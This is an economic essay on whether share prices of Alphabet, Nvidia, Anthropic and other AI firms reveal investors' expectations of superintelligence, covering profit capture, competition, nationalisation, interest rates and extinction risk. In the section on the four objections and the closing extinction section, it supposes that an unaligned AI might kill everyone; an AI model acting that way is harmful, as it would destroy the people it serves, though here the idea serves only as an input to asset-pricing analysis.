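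Comparisons with stock indices do limit how large the reaction can have been. Alphabet was worth about half a trillion dollars at the time. On the cautious assumptions, H accounts for a premium of $0.36 trillion, so if AlphaGo had persuaded investors to raise p from 5% to 10%, the premium would have grown by $0.18 trillion and the shares by about 36%. Anyone would have noticed a rise that large, which is twelve times the normal weekly noise. A gain of two points corresponds to raising p by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if noise hid another six points of the reaction, investors can't have raised p by much more than one percentage point.

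This is the strongest evidence in Baumann's post about what investors thought, though it depends on the inputs. Suppose investors gave Alphabet a 5% chance of winning instead of 20%, and expected its shareholders to keep 0.5% of the gains instead of 2.5%. Doubling p from 5% to 10% would have raised the share price by just under two points, which is what he observed.

Investors may also have expected the result. DeepMind had announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. If investors then gave AlphaGo an even chance of beating Lee, half of any effect on the price would have come before the match. That would reduce the expected jump from 36% to about 18%, which is still far too large to miss.

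An investor who believed H would have had reason to double p that week, from 5% to 10%, only if she thought AlphaGo's victory was about twice as likely if superintelligence arrives within ten years as if it doesn't. Some people did see the match that way, but Baumann writes that he does not consider AlphaGo strong evidence of discontinuous progress. An investor could agree with him about Go and still put p at 10% because of, for example, faster chips or progress in language and vision. She would have had no reason to buy more Alphabet shares in March 2016. The lack of a large price move that week is evidence against the idea that investors saw AlphaGo as a turning point, but not against the idea that they believed H before the match and continued to believe it.

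### The record to December 2026

Eight more years of prices are now available. The table shows each investment's value as a multiple of its starting value, with dividends reinvested, and its change so far in 2026. The Nvidia figures come from Total Real Returns. Nvidia's change to December also relies on The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026), which reports that the shares closed on December 1 about 34% below their October record. The period from the end of 2022 begins a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

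| | End of 2013 to end of 2017 | End of 2013 to end of 2025 | End of 2022 to end of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 1.9 | 11.2 | 3.6 | −15% (to November 20) |
| Nvidia | 12.7 | 494 | 12.8 | about −15% (to December 1) |
| Nasdaq-100 fund | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2.3 | +19% (to October 28) |
| S&P 500 fund | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 | +14% (to October 28) |

Both funds lost part of their 2026 gains in November. By December 2 the S&P 500 was up 8.1% for the year and the Nasdaq Composite was up 6.2%, excluding dividends, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). The S&P 500 covers about 500 large American companies from every industry, and the Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange.

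Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer when ChatGPT came out, has beaten the Nasdaq-100 since the start of 2014 but has probably trailed it since the end of 2022. Gulf News put Microsoft's market value at $3.8 trillion on November 19, 2026. Before dividends, that is about twelve times its value at the start of 2014 but only a little more than twice its value at the end of 2022. The Nasdaq-100 fund had grown to 2.8 times its end-2022 value by late October.

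The result of repeating Baumann's first comparison depends on the end date. At the end of 2025, Alphabet shares bought at the end of 2013 were worth 46% more than the same amount invested in the Nasdaq-100 fund. By November 20, 2026, most of that lead had gone. The Alphabet shares were then worth about 9.5 times their original price, while the fund had stood at 9.1 times in late October, before the November fall. Over twelve years, a share that deviates from its index as much as Alphabet does could easily finish even 46% ahead by chance.

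Over the same period, many forecasters came to expect advanced AI much sooner. If Alphabet's record against the Nasdaq-100 looks much the same before and after that shift, either investors' expectations did not shift in the same way or the comparison is a poor way to detect such shifts. The data are noisy enough to make the second explanation easy to believe.

### Comparing AI companies with an index of AI companies

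Some of this insensitivity comes from the choice of index. By the end of 2017, Alphabet had gained 88%, the Nasdaq-100 fund 85% and the S&P 500 fund 57%, so Alphabet had outperformed the Nasdaq-100 fund by 3 points and the S&P 500 fund by 31. Baumann had a reason to prefer the Nasdaq-100, because subtracting its return removes whatever was good for technology companies in general, such as the growth of online advertising and smartphones. But if investors had begun to expect superintelligence, they would have bought Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Nvidia as well as Alphabet. These are all in the Nasdaq-100, so subtracting its return also removes part of the effect of that expectation.

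The problem has grown as AI companies have become larger. According to Nasdaq (2025), technology companies made up 61% of the Nasdaq-100 by weight in June 2025, with Nvidia and Microsoft at about 9% each. CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) estimates that 44% of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does.

Suppose investors raise p, which lifts every AI-related share by 30% and leaves the others unchanged. If AI-related shares make up 44% of the index, the index gains 13% and each of them outperforms it by 17 points. If they make up 61%, the index gains 18% and the outperformance shrinks to 12 points. In an index made entirely of AI companies, their shares would on average only match the index, however strongly investors believed in superintelligence.

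An index that leaves out the AI companies would be a better comparison, but it requires deciding which companies count as AI companies. CNA calculates that six companies produced 57% of the S&P 500's gains between April and the autumn of 2026, and that without them the index would have risen by about 4% instead of 10%. It presents this as evidence that most of the market's gains come from AI. But the six include Apple, which earns most of its money from phones. The 44% estimate has the same weakness, because almost every large company now has something to do with AI.

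### Choosing Nvidia in hindsight

Nvidia seems to refute Baumann's claim that AI companies do not outperform. Money invested in its shares at the end of 2013 had grown 494-fold by the end of 2025, when it was worth 64 times as much as the same investment in the Nasdaq-100 fund. Baumann could have seen the start of this rise in 2018, when the shares had already gone up more than twelvefold in four years.

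Nvidia is a biased choice because we pick it today knowing how well it did. In 2014 it mainly sold graphics chips for video games. An investor looking for the company most likely to profit from AI might just as well have picked IBM, whose Watson system had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and whose share price fell over the next four years. Among many candidates, some will do very well by luck. If a hundred shares each varied randomly relative to the index by as much as Alphabet has, after twelve years the luckiest would probably be worth four or five times as much as an equal investment in the index.

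Nvidia did far better than that, so luck in the share price doesn't explain its performance. It sold the chips that almost every AI developer needed, and its profits grew as a result. Investors could even have made a case for chipmakers in advance, because a supplier to all the developers does well whichever of them wins. But a fair test of what investors believed has to use companies that someone named at the time and gave reasons for, as Baumann did with Alphabet, rather than a company chosen now, such as Nvidia.

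### GPT-6 Astra and the fall in November 2026

Recent AI news has been much bigger than a game of Go, and gives another chance to look for market reactions. In early September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, and on Sunday, September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that the model had achieved AGI. When American markets reopened on Tuesday after a holiday, CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, rose 15%, SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%, and Nvidia fell 2% (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). When Huang made a similar claim on a podcast in March, Nvidia's shares fell 0.3%.

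If investors had concluded that superintelligence was closer, Nvidia should have gained along with the others. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the market was responding, but in the shares of the companies most dependent on OpenAI, because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year. On his account, investors had raised the premium formula's probability that OpenAI would be the company to profit, but may not have changed p. Luria also thought that traders sell Nvidia shares to fund purchases of other stocks. Nvidia's 2% fall is also small enough to be noise.

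CoreWeave's debts magnify the effect of any change in its prospects on its share price. If a company has assets worth $100 billion and debts of $80 billion, $20 billion is left for the shareholders. If good news then raises the value of the assets by 3%, the shareholders have $23 billion and their shares are up 15%. A modest improvement in OpenAI's prospects as a customer could therefore explain CoreWeave's whole 15% jump, with no change in anyone's timelines.

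The timing also makes this a poor event study. The release had begun the Thursday before, so investors could have traded on it on Friday, and they had been expecting the model for weeks. The new information by Tuesday was Huang's opinion, and his company sells the chips. Basil Halperin, one of the economists who had warned against reading AI timelines from share prices, told Roytburg that stocks "are a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things."

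There were several examples in the following two months. AI shares fell steeply in November, and Boursorama's *Les fluctuations brutales du marché de l'IA en novembre* lists the reasons investors gave. They doubted spending on data centres would pay off, and they feared higher interest rates. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections raised the prospect of tighter regulation, and Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia. Nvidia lost more than $2 trillion of market value from its October peak. Reports of the Nasdaq Composite's fall that month range from 2.7%, in CFi.CN's *AI可持续疑虑重创科技股 11月成18年最差* (2026), to 3.8%, in Asianet Newsable's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*. CFi.CN calls it the worst November in 18 years.

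Each of these worries can lower a share price without making superintelligence less likely. Higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits in ten years. Regulation could reduce how much of the gains developers keep, and doubts about data centres reduce expected profits from ordinary business. Someone who held these inputs fixed and inferred p from Nvidia's price would have concluded that investors abandoned short timelines in November and partly returned to them a few weeks later.

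Huang's return shows how large the noise in stock prices can be. When Nvidia reinstated him on Monday, November 23, its shares rose 31.5% in a day and its market value grew by nearly $1 trillion, according to HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*. That gain is not much less than the roughly $1.4 trillion that raising p from 5% to 10% would add to the combined value of all AI developers, on the cautious assumptions and at today's world output. If a laboratory had announced a real step toward superintelligence on the same day, nobody could have separated the two effects in Nvidia's price.

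### Whether revenue explains the gains

Someone who counted the lack of outperformance against H in 2018 should also count later outperformance in its favour. By the end of 2025, Alphabet had beaten the index by a wide margin since ChatGPT's release, and Nvidia was worth twelve times as much as three years before. If Baumann's test were sound, these gains would show that investors were moving toward H. But a more ordinary explanation is that the companies now sell far more.

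Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew about sixteenfold, from about $6 billion at the end of 2022 to $96 billion in the latest figure Roytburg gives, which was up 106% in a year. Its shares rose about fourteenfold over roughly the same period, to late October 2026, and after the November fall they stood at about eleven times their starting price. Investors therefore now pay less for each dollar of Nvidia's sales than they did in late 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

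The wider market gives a similar picture. HeadTopics reports that earnings per share at S&P 500 companies were on course to grow by more than 25% for a third quarter in a row. Yet the index traded at about 17 times expected earnings at the beginning of December, the lowest since 2023 according to The Business Times. The profits from superintelligence lie in the future, so if investors had raised p sharply, prices should have grown faster than current profits, but prices have grown more slowly.

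This makes ordinary revenue the better explanation of the outperformance, but it doesn't show that p stayed the same. Investors pay a high price per dollar of sales when they expect sales to grow, and the ratio normally falls once the growth has arrived. Halperin also told Roytburg that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates have climbed by three to four percentage points since 2021. Higher rates reduce the value of distant profits, so investors could have become more confident about superintelligence while paying less for each dollar of earnings. However, *Anthropic's IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud* (2026), a commentary in The Business Times, reports that as of October, shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had risen by an average of 10% in 2026, about half as much as the Nasdaq-100. Higher interest rates lower the price of most shares, so they do not easily explain why these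 three lagged in a year of rapid progress in AI.

Nvidia's revenue also depends partly on beliefs about superintelligence. Most of it comes from companies building data centres, and some of those companies are buying chips because their leaders expect AI to become far more capable. Their spending appears in Nvidia's accounts as ordinary sales, so an investor who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can value Nvidia entirely on its order book and still pay a price that depends on other people's short timelines. The price would fall if those customers changed their minds, even if no shareholder had ever shared their view.

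## How much of the gain the developers' shareholders would keep

Baumann assumed that the developer of superintelligence would keep 5% of the value it creates, but he gave no source for this figure. His formula multiplies that percentage by the probability of superintelligence, so the premium depends equally on both. If shareholders kept only 0.5%, a 10% chance of superintelligence would add as much to a share price as a 1% chance would if they kept 5%.

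No company has made a profit close to 5% of world output. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, a proposal for sharing out extreme AI profits, found no historical example of a company whose yearly profit exceeded 1%. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, made about 0.06%, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco made more than 0.1%. Nvidia's recent quarterly revenue of $96 billion, repeated for a full year, would be 0.3% of today's world output, and its profit would be lower. To make a profit of 5% of world output at a 20% margin, a developer would need sales equal to a quarter of world output. No past company could sell a substitute for all human work, so these precedents don't rule out 5%, but they make it a bold assumption.

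### What innovators have kept so far

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised* (2005), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much companies keep of the gain from new technology. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, the saving goes either to its customers as a lower price or to its owners as a higher profit. Schumpeterian profits are what a company earns from an innovation on top of the normal return on its capital. Nordhaus estimated equations linking these profits to productivity growth in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, both overall and for major industries. He concluded that producers had captured a "miniscule fraction" of the gains and that most had gone to consumers.

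His 2004 version of the work, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, put the fraction at about 2.2%. It estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain, and that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy them. At a discount rate of 9%, a dollar a year forever is worth about $11.10 today, while yearly payments that start at a dollar and shrink by 20% a year are worth about $3.45, or 31% as much. Multiplying 7% by 31% gives 2.2%.

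The shrinking of the developer's share of the economy matters as much for Baumann's argument as the 2.2% does. The premium formula values the winner at 20 dollars for each dollar of yearly profit, which assumes that the profit keeps growing with the economy. An investor who expects the developer's share to shrink by 20% a year will pay only about four dollars for each dollar of profit. A developer could earn Baumann's 5% in its first year and still be worth a fifth of what the premium formula gives.

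Nordhaus blamed the 1990s bubble in technology shares on what he called the alchemist fallacy. Someone who learned to turn lead into gold might expect to become immensely rich, forgetting that gold would become cheap once others learned the process. Similarly, if many companies could run superintelligent machines that do any job, the price of having a job done would fall toward the cost of running the machine.

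But 2.2% is an average over half a century of mostly ordinary innovations, including many that rivals could copy quickly. It doesn't show how much the most successful innovator kept, and investors in AI developers hope their companies will keep more than the average. None of those innovations replaced workers in general, either. Wages make up roughly half of world income, and superintelligence could redirect much of that money to whoever owns the machines.

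O'Keefe and colleagues give further reasons to expect concentrated profits. AI may be a natural oligopoly, an industry that a few companies come to dominate because building a system is expensive and running another copy is cheap. A general system can also apply what it learns in one field to others, which favours companies that work in many fields at once. They add that if abilities prove hard to transfer, AI might instead produce separate monopolies in different industries. So Nordhaus's estimate is a reasonable default for someone who expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did, but a poor guide for someone who expects one developer to pull far ahead.

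### Competition, open models and suppliers

Halperin told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could make their industry like ride-hailing, where Uber and Lyft earn money but are "not as profitable as Google or Apple." Passengers who find the two apps interchangeable choose the cheaper ride, so neither company can charge much more than the ride costs to provide.

Suppose an AI model can review a contract for $5 of computing, and the review is worth $100 to the customer. A developer with no rivals could charge nearly $100. If a second developer has an equally good model, each will undercut the other until the price is close to $5, and the customer will keep nearly all the value. If one of them then improves its model so that its review is worth $110, it can charge about $15, because at any higher price the customer does better with the rival's $5 review. Of that $110, the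 developer keeps about $10 as profit, which is the difference in value between its review and the rival's. That profit disappears once the rival catches up.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit prices even if only one company leads. If a free model does a review worth $80 for the same $5 of computing, the leader can charge at most $35. According to The Business Times, the price of using AI models is falling while the cost of building them rises, and businesses can switch to cheaper open-weight models from China. But a free model limits prices much less if it can't do the work. A developer whose system could design a working drug in a week would not have to match the price of one that could only summarise the research.

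Price wars also require spare capacity. If neither developer has enough chips to serve every customer, both can charge high prices, but then the companies that supply the chips and data centres can raise theirs. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was more than five times Anthropic's in the third quarter. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due within 12 months. That is more than the $67.8 billion of revenue the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has already ordered.

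Those contracts could also protect Anthropic. If superintelligence made computing extremely valuable, a developer that had fixed a price for it years earlier would keep a gain that would otherwise go to its suppliers.

Stock market investors can still share in profits that go to suppliers instead of the developer's shareholders, because they can buy shares in Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the large cloud companies. Baumann could answer this part of the objection by looking at developers and suppliers together. Low prices are a bigger problem for him because the gains then go to customers, and companies that compete with one another for business pass much of their gain on to the public.

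### Taxes and nationalisation

Ordinary company taxes take roughly a fifth of profits, which makes little difference to an argument about orders of magnitude. Governments facing mass unemployment and one extremely profitable company would probably tax it more heavily, but even a special tax of 70% would leave 30% of the profit.

Chow and colleagues consider it "extremely plausible" that a government would try to nationalise a company that built truly transformative AI, to distribute the benefits more widely. A government could get most of the same result without taking the shares by fixing prices, requiring the developer to license its system to competitors, or making itself the only permitted customer. If it did buy the company, it might pay the market price from before the breakthrough. Shareholders would then get their money back but miss the windfall that was supposed to justify a high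 share price.

The risk of nationalisation probably rises with the size of the profit. Few governments would bother to nationalise one of five similar developers with thin margins. A single company that controlled the most powerful technology in the world would be a much more attractive target, and Baumann's calculation depends on there being such a company.

### Limits that developers set on themselves

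When Chow and colleagues wrote in January 2023, OpenAI had a capped-profit structure. Its first investors could earn at most a hundred times their investment, so someone who had put in $10 million could never receive more than $1 billion. A cap like this reduces investors' returns only in futures where the company becomes extremely successful, and the superintelligence premium comes from those futures.

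OpenAI abandoned the cap on October 28, 2025, in a reorganisation reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold ordinary shares that rise in proportion to the company's value. The nonprofit that controls the company, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

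The Foundation's 26% stake does not reduce the value of other shares, since a charity collects the same profit per share as any other owner. But the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets what OpenAI calls "significant additional equity", with more shares the further the price has risen. The Foundation's stake was initially worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion and puts the threshold near $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. A company that kept 5% of today's world output would be worth about $118 trillion. The Foundation would therefore receive more shares in nearly every future in which OpenAI wins on Baumann's terms, leaving other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

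The Windfall Clause would have a similar purpose but work through profits instead of shares. A company would promise in advance to give away part of any profit that is extremely large compared with the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with brackets like those of an income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. The row for a company earning 2% of world output is their own example, and the other rows apply the same brackets to different profits.

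| Yearly profit, as a share of world output | Amount owed, as a share of world output | Part of the profit owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.809% | 16% |
| 20% | 6.809% | 34% |

On Baumann's figures, a company that signed the clause would give up 16% of its profits, which would lower the capture share from 5% to 4.2%. If H adds $30 to Anthropic's share price, as it does on the cautious assumptions, signing would cost shareholders about $5 of that. Baumann is clearly right here that a loss matters only "by a bit". *The Windfall Clause* argues that American law would permit directors to sign, partly because a windfall is so unlikely that the promise costs little in expectation. Shareholders who believed H would expect it to cost them noticeably more.

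Anthropic has set no fixed limit on its profits, but it is a public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says this form lets directors pursue a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's mission is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Its directors could therefore sell a superintelligent system cheaply, or delay it, when an ordinary company would maximise profit.

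Public shareholders could do little about such a decision. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to keep the company to its mission, holds another special share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. The trustees neither gain nor lose money from that share, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, and a committee that the founders are likely to control must approve one of the four directors. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The people with the final say would therefore own a lot of stock, although the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

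Investors may pay somewhat less for shares in a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can't show the size of the discount, because both are public benefit corporations. The discount is probably small for the ordinary business, where serving customers well usually makes money too. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by Head Topics, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Superintelligence could raise that cost to trillions of dollars. Investors can't learn from the prospectus what the directors would do then. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times and also warns that the company may not achieve that purpose.

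### Winners that investors cannot buy

Share prices can also fail to reflect an expectation of superintelligence if the company likely to build it has no listed shares. Chow and colleagues imagined investors who expect transformative AI within 12 months but think OpenAI will build it. Stock indexes would not reflect the expected profit, because none included OpenAI. This was a strong objection in 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic were private.

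Public investors were never completely shut out of the private developers, because listed companies owned parts of them. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion after the 2025 reorganisation, according to Fortune (2025), and the deal gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation, a stake of that size would be worth about $340 billion, or 9% of Microsoft's market value. If OpenAI's value doubled, Microsoft's shares should rise by about 9%, which ordinary news could easily hide. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its offer price.

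The listings of 2026 weaken the objection for current prices, but not for older ones. Investors can now buy Anthropic directly and xAI through SpaceX, but OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence are still private. Halperin told Roytburg in September that the two leading laboratories were private, and only one of them has listed since. Baumann's comparison ended in 2018, and Anthropic's shares have traded for less than a month, so for nearly all the time people have argued about short timelines, investors could not buy shares in the companies most committed to building superintelligence.

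The winner might also be a company that doesn't exist yet, as Anthropic didn't in 2018, but this is less likely if timelines are short. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, a company founded in 2028 would have a year to overtake rivals that have ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

Superintelligence would be bad for some AI companies. Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to manufacture them. A system that could do all economically relevant work could also design chips, so Nvidia's customers could use it to replace Nvidia's engineers. Those customers would still need factories, which take years to build, so TSMC might gain while Nvidia lost. Nvidia's stakes in AI developers would offset some of its loss. An investor with short timelines might therefore buy Nvidia shares for the sales the company will make before superintelligence arrives, and plan to sell the shares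 before then. If the shares fell, it could mean that investors thought superintelligence was either further off or about to arrive.

### Multiplying the losses

Baumann replied that doubts about profits lower the expected value, but not by orders of magnitude. He applied this to the objection as a whole, without counting the separate ways to lose the money.

Suppose competition leaves shareholders with 40% of what they would otherwise keep, which brings Baumann's 5% down to 2%, close to Nordhaus's average. Suppliers leave them 60% of that, governments 50%, and the company's own commitments 80%, slightly less than the Windfall Clause would. These figures are guesses, but none is extreme. If the losses are independent, we can multiply them:

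0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.096

The expected capture share falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Four moderate doubts together have reduced it by an order of magnitude.

The losses may not be independent, however. We can treat each figure as the chance that shareholders avoid that loss completely, so that competition wipes out profits in 60% of futures and does no harm in the other 40%. If the losses all tend to occur in the same futures, shareholders who avoid the loss from competition also avoid the other losses, and they keep the full 5% in 40% of cases. The losses could coincide in this way if the main uncertainty is whether society continues to respect large private fortunes.

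But governments may mainly nationalise developers that have no serious rivals. Suppose they nationalise 80% of those developers and 30% of the rest, or 50% overall. Shareholders would then avoid losses from both competition and nationalisation in only 8% of futures. The last column of the table shows how much H would have added to Alphabet's price in 2018 if Alphabet had a one-in-five chance of winning.

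| How the losses are related | Expected capture share | Reduction from 5% | Added to Alphabet's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strike in the same futures | 2.0% | 2.5 times | 36% |
| Independent | 0.5% | 10 times | 9% |
| Governments mostly seize developers without rivals | 0.2% | 26 times | 3.5% |

Baumann's reply therefore holds against any one of these doubts, and against all four if they would come true together. It fails if the doubts are independent, and by a wider margin if the developers that escape competition are the ones governments take over. For H even to double the 2018 price, Alphabet's chance of winning multiplied by its capture share had to be at least 1.1%, as with a 22% chance of winning and a 5% capture share.

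Looking at the whole industry helps him less than one might expect. It removes the loss to suppliers and the question of which company wins. If the other three losses are independent, the capture share becomes 0.8%. In 2018, H would then have added about $0.6 trillion to the combined value of every company that might profit, which is less than Alphabet alone was worth.

Baumann has a better defence, which is that a developer might keep more than 5%. If there is a one in ten chance that a single company takes over most of the world's work and keeps 30% of output, the expected capture share is at least 3%, even if shareholders get nothing otherwise. The average depends mostly on the futures that are best for shareholders, so someone who takes such dominance seriously can accept every objection above and still expect H to have a large effect on prices. A commenter under *What does the stock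 market tell us about AI timelines?* took the opposite view, that if many companies share in AI, Google might gain faster than the average company but not by a huge factor. Baumann himself expects a gradual, distributed transition, and someone who believes H but shares that expectation should expect a small capture share.

A smaller capture share also raises the probability of superintelligence that today's prices imply. Morningstar's base case leaves $0.6 trillion of Anthropic's December price unexplained. With a one-in-five chance of winning and an average capture share of 2.5%, that amount implied an 11% chance of superintelligence within ten years. With a capture share of 0.5%, it implies a 55% chance. At 0.2%, the implied probability is above 100%, so investors can't have held all of those assumptions and also paid $0.6 trillion for the chance of superintelligence.

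## How interest rates, extinction and hedging change the price

Baumann's argument depends on belief in superintelligence raising the price of AI shares. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish doubt that it would, and *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* gives four reasons. The first two concern how much money public shareholders would receive, since governments or the developers themselves may keep profits from shareholders, and the winner may be a private company. The other two concern what that money would be worth. An unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human values, might kill everyone and leave all shares worthless. If AI instead made the world much richer, interest rates would rise, which would lower the present value of future profits.

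### Why faster growth can lower share prices

A share is worth the discounted sum of its future dividends. If dividends grow at a rate g and investors discount them at a rate r, each year's dividend is worth (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r) times as much today as the one before. The St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, adds up this endless series and gets a price of (1 + g)D ÷ (r − g), where D is the current dividend. The sum is finite only if r is larger than g. The economist John Cochrane (2018), in *stock gyrations*, uses the simpler form

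P ÷ D = 1 ÷ (r − g)

where P is the price. Small changes in either rate have large effects. If shares cost 40 times their dividends, r − g is 2.5%. An increase of half a percentage point in r lowers the ratio to 33, and a decrease of half a point raises it to 50.

In this formula, faster growth seems to be good for shares, because a higher g makes the denominator smaller. But r also depends on growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and many would rather borrow. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Economists write this as

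r = ρ + γg

- **r** is the real interest rate.
- **ρ** (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people would mark down the future even if they expected to be no richer.
- **g** is the yearly growth of consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services.
- **γ** (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. If γ is 2, she values it a quarter as much.

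If dividends grow as fast as the economy, we can put this interest rate into the price formula:

P ÷ D = 1 ÷ (ρ + γg − g) = 1 ÷ (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

This leaves out the extra return that investors demand for the risk of owning shares. The table shows what happens when growth rises from 2% to 10% a year and ρ is 3%.

| γ | Interest rate at 2% growth | Interest rate at 10% growth | Price ÷ dividend at 2% growth | Price ÷ dividend at 10% growth |
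|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.6% | 11% | 38 | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 33 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 6% | 18% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 7% | 23% | 20 | 8 |

When γ is 1, the two effects cancel. When γ is higher, interest rates rise more than dividend growth, so news of faster growth lowers share prices. This also affects the premium formula, where m is the winner's value when superintelligence arrives, per dollar of its yearly profit. The m = 20 used so far matches the table's value for γ = 2 and ordinary growth. If superintelligence raised growth to 10% and the winner's profit grew at the same rate, m would be about 8, and the premium would shrink by more than half.

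### Which way the effect goes

Chow and colleagues seem to have reversed the condition in their text. They write that higher growth lowers average share prices if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ (sigma), is greater than one. This elasticity measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change, and in this formula it equals 1 ÷ γ. When σ is above one, γ is below one, and the table shows prices rising in that case, so the text should say "less than one".

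Chow, Halperin and Mazlish repeat the sentence in a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), but then apply the condition correctly. They cite an estimate of σ = 0.1 from British mortgage data and say it would make share prices fall sharply on news of faster growth. Cochrane also states the condition correctly. The error doesn't undermine their main point that the direction of the price change is uncertain.

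Economists disagree about the value of γ, which Cochrane says is usually between about a half and two. He thought a γ above one was more likely in the case he was trying to explain, a fall in share prices in early 2018 while the economy looked strong. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a review of earlier research in which estimates of σ for the United States average 0.594, which implies a γ of about 1.7. The model uses about 1.5, partly because people in richer countries seem more willing to shift their spending over time. With a γ of 1.5, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% halves share prices relative to dividends.

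Other evidence points the opposite way. According to Chow and colleagues, economists who study share prices typically assume an elasticity above one, which puts γ below one. Chow and colleagues also compare countries and find that an extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real interest rate that is 0.53 points higher on average. If that number measures γ, faster growth should raise share prices, but errors in measuring expected growth would make the estimate too low. The mortgage estimate implies that γ is 10, which would make the interest rate 23% even with ordinary growth of 2%. Real rates are far lower, so γ can't be 10 if the simple formula is right.

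The formula also assumes that growth changes immediately and permanently. Under H, superintelligence has only a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose that if it arrives, it comes at the end of the ten years and permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. With γ = 2, an investor certain that it will arrive would pay about 12.5 times current dividends for the whole stock market instead of 20. At a 10% probability, the market would fall by only about 4% with γ = 2 and rise by about 12% with γ = 0.8. Either change would be easy to miss among the market's ordinary movements.

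Transformative AI could raise growth well above 10%. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year. At 30% growth and γ = 2, the interest rate would be 63%, and shares would cost about three times their dividends. With γ = 0.8, the formula gives no finite price, because dividends would grow faster than investors discount them. The formula is a poor guide to such extreme growth because it assumes that growth continues forever, which is impossible at 30% a year. An actual valuation would depend on how long the boom lasted.

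### Extinction

A share in the company that builds superintelligence is worth nothing to an investor if the superintelligence kills everyone, so investors should count only the futures in which people survive. An investor might think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 90% chance of causing extinction if it does. That leaves a 5% chance that it arrives in that time and she survives to profit from it. She would pay the same superintelligence premium as someone who gives it a 5% chance of arriving and sees no risk of extinction.

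Chow and colleagues call this the most important of their four reasons, but it changes the premium by an order of magnitude only for people who think extinction is very likely. In a 2022 survey they cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. That would lower the premium by only a tenth. The earlier calculations assumed that shareholders get nothing in half the cases where their company wins, so they already allow for a fairly high risk of extinction.

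Extinction risk should also lower the prices of shares that have nothing to do with AI. It raises ρ in the interest-rate equation, since people who may not be alive in ten years have less reason to save. A permanent 1% yearly risk raises ρ from 3% to 4%. With γ = 2 and ordinary growth, the price of a share then falls from 20 times its dividend to about 17. If the risk is limited to the next ten years and totals 10%, the price falls by about 8%.

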